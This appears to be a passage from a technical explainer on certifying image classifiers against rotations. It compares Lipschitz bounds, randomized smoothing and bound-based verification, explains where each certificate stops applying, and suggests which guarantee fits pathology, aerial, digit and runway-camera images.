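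Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores change offer a third way to use the reduction. If no change of length δ can move the list of scores by more than Lδ, *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the certified radius as the margin divided by √2 L. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and computing it takes one run of the network. For the half-black, half-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius would allow angles to be spaced 0.076 degrees apart. About 1,200 angles would then cover 90 degrees, and the full circle if the network is exactly invariant to 90-degree rotations. Li and colleagues' bound on the gaps between angles is deterministic, so the whole certificate would be too. Large enough margins are hard to get, however, and Cullen and colleagues note that such networks often certify smaller radii than smoothing does.

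### When the rotation differs from the one assumed

The certificate describes a rotation that a camera cannot produce and an attacker doesn't have to use. In the table below, "lost" means the proof no longer applies, although the label may still be correct.

| Change | Exact quarter turns | Smoothing | Verification with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another interpolation rule | kept | lost, unless the certified radius has room to spare | lost, unless the bounds include the other rule |
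| Off-centre rotation | usually lost | lost | lost, unless the bounds include shifts |
| Rotation before cropping | kept for quarter turns if the crop is centred | kept if the circular mask applies and the scale is unchanged | lost if the corners differ |
| Shifted crop | usually lost | lost | lost, unless the bounds include shifts |
| Change of perspective | lost | lost | lost, unless the bounds describe the camera's motion |

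The bounds depend on the interpolation rule. In the 3 by 3 image with one bright pixel, the bilinear bounds for the top-right corner run from 0.518 to 0.586 for rotations between 40 and 50 degrees. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives that corner a value of 1 at 45 degrees, well outside those bounds. The reduction to 90 degrees still holds under the new rule, but that range needs a new certificate.

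Li and colleagues' combined certificates allow an extra pixel change of length 0.05 to account for inexact rotations. Saving a rotated image as an ordinary file rounds its pixel values to 256 levels, which typically changes a CIFAR-10 image by a length of about 0.06 and a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph by about 0.4. Rounding can therefore use up the whole allowance, though a certificate with a larger radius may still cover it. A verifier can handle rounding more easily by widening each pixel's bounds by half a level, or 0.002, on both sides.

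Rotating an image by an angle θ about a point at distance d from its middle is the same as rotating it about the middle and then shifting it by 2d sin(θ/2). For a 30-degree rotation with d = 10 pixels, the shift is 5.2 pixels. The shift can break the quarter-turn guarantee too, because strides and padding usually make a network sensitive to position.

The reduction to 90 degrees would fail if the centre of rotation were off by even half a pixel. Cohen and colleagues number the pixels from 1 to n, which puts the middle of the image at (n + 1)/2 along each axis, but their printed formula rotates about n/2. Taken literally, the formula turns the image by 90 degrees and also shifts it by one pixel, so part of the image leaves the frame. The published software may use a different centre, so anyone who combines the methods should check that its 90-degree rotation exactly permutes the pixels.

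A verifier can include off-centre rotations by treating the shift as two more parameters, but this multiplies the number of pieces to check. For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, Cohen and colleagues divided the range into steps of 0.2 pixels, or 100 boxes, and certified 98 percent of digits in 1.34 seconds per image. Combining those boxes with 60 pieces for the angle would give 6,000 pieces and take about 80 seconds per image at the same speed. Li and colleagues also certify shifts, but with reflected instead of black padding. Separate certificates for rotating x and for shifting x do not cover an image that is both rotated and shifted.

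The circular mask keeps their certificate valid if an attacker rotates a larger photograph before the software crops it, provided the centres match and no resizing takes place in between. Rotating first fills the corners with real scenery, while rotating the crop leaves black areas there, but the mask removes everything outside the circle, and the pixels inside are the same in either order. If the crop moves to one side, the circle contains a different part of the scene and the certificate no longer applies.

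None of the guarantees holds exactly when someone turns the slide or the camera, even by 90 degrees, because the sensor records new noise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value moves a 224 by 224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 3.9, which is well outside a certified radius of 0.64. A certificate for rotations in the image plane also does not cover views from a camera that turns sideways.

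### Which guarantee suits which images

In pathology, exact invariance under quarter turns and reflections is a sensible starting point, because it holds for every patch without a separate proof. A hospital can add it to an existing classifier by averaging its outputs over the eight rotated and reflected views of each patch. Developers should still measure accuracy at the angles in between. *GMR-Conv* (2025) tested an approximately equivariant network at 12 angles on two collections of tissue images. On one, PatchCamelyon, the network's accuracy fell much less at intermediate angles than the comparison networks' did.

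Accuracy at intermediate angles matters more for aerial images because their angle varies with the flight path. This favours steerable filters with a multiple of four orientations, and an image width that meets the stride condition. *GMR-Conv* included two aerial image collections in its 12-angle tests. Average accuracy is not enough if someone might choose the angle deliberately. A certificate over 90 degrees would then add protection over the full circle, but no published certificate yet covers that range for large aerial photographs.

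For digits, the range of rotations covered should usually stop well short of a half turn, because a 6 can become a 9. Smoothing and verification both allow such a limit, and both certify nearly all handwritten digits within 30 degrees. Verification is better here because it is deterministic and takes less than a second per image. For large photographs, smoothing is more useful because verifiers that examine every layer do not yet scale to them, but the user must be able to accept lower accuracy and a long wait. If the photographs are upright and nobody needs a guarantee, a network that keeps orientation information until its last layer is the better choice.

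Bounds for runway cameras must cover small rolls and changes of perspective. Cohen and colleagues rule out smoothing for this use because they require deterministic guarantees. Their verifier handles only classification so far, and they name object detection, which must also locate the runway in the image, as the next step. A proof that takes seconds is too slow for live video, so engineers would have to run it on recorded approaches before the system enters service. Such a test can reveal weak networks, but it doesn't certify the frames the camera records later. Quarter-turn symmetry adds little here because an airliner doesn't roll 90 degrees on approach.
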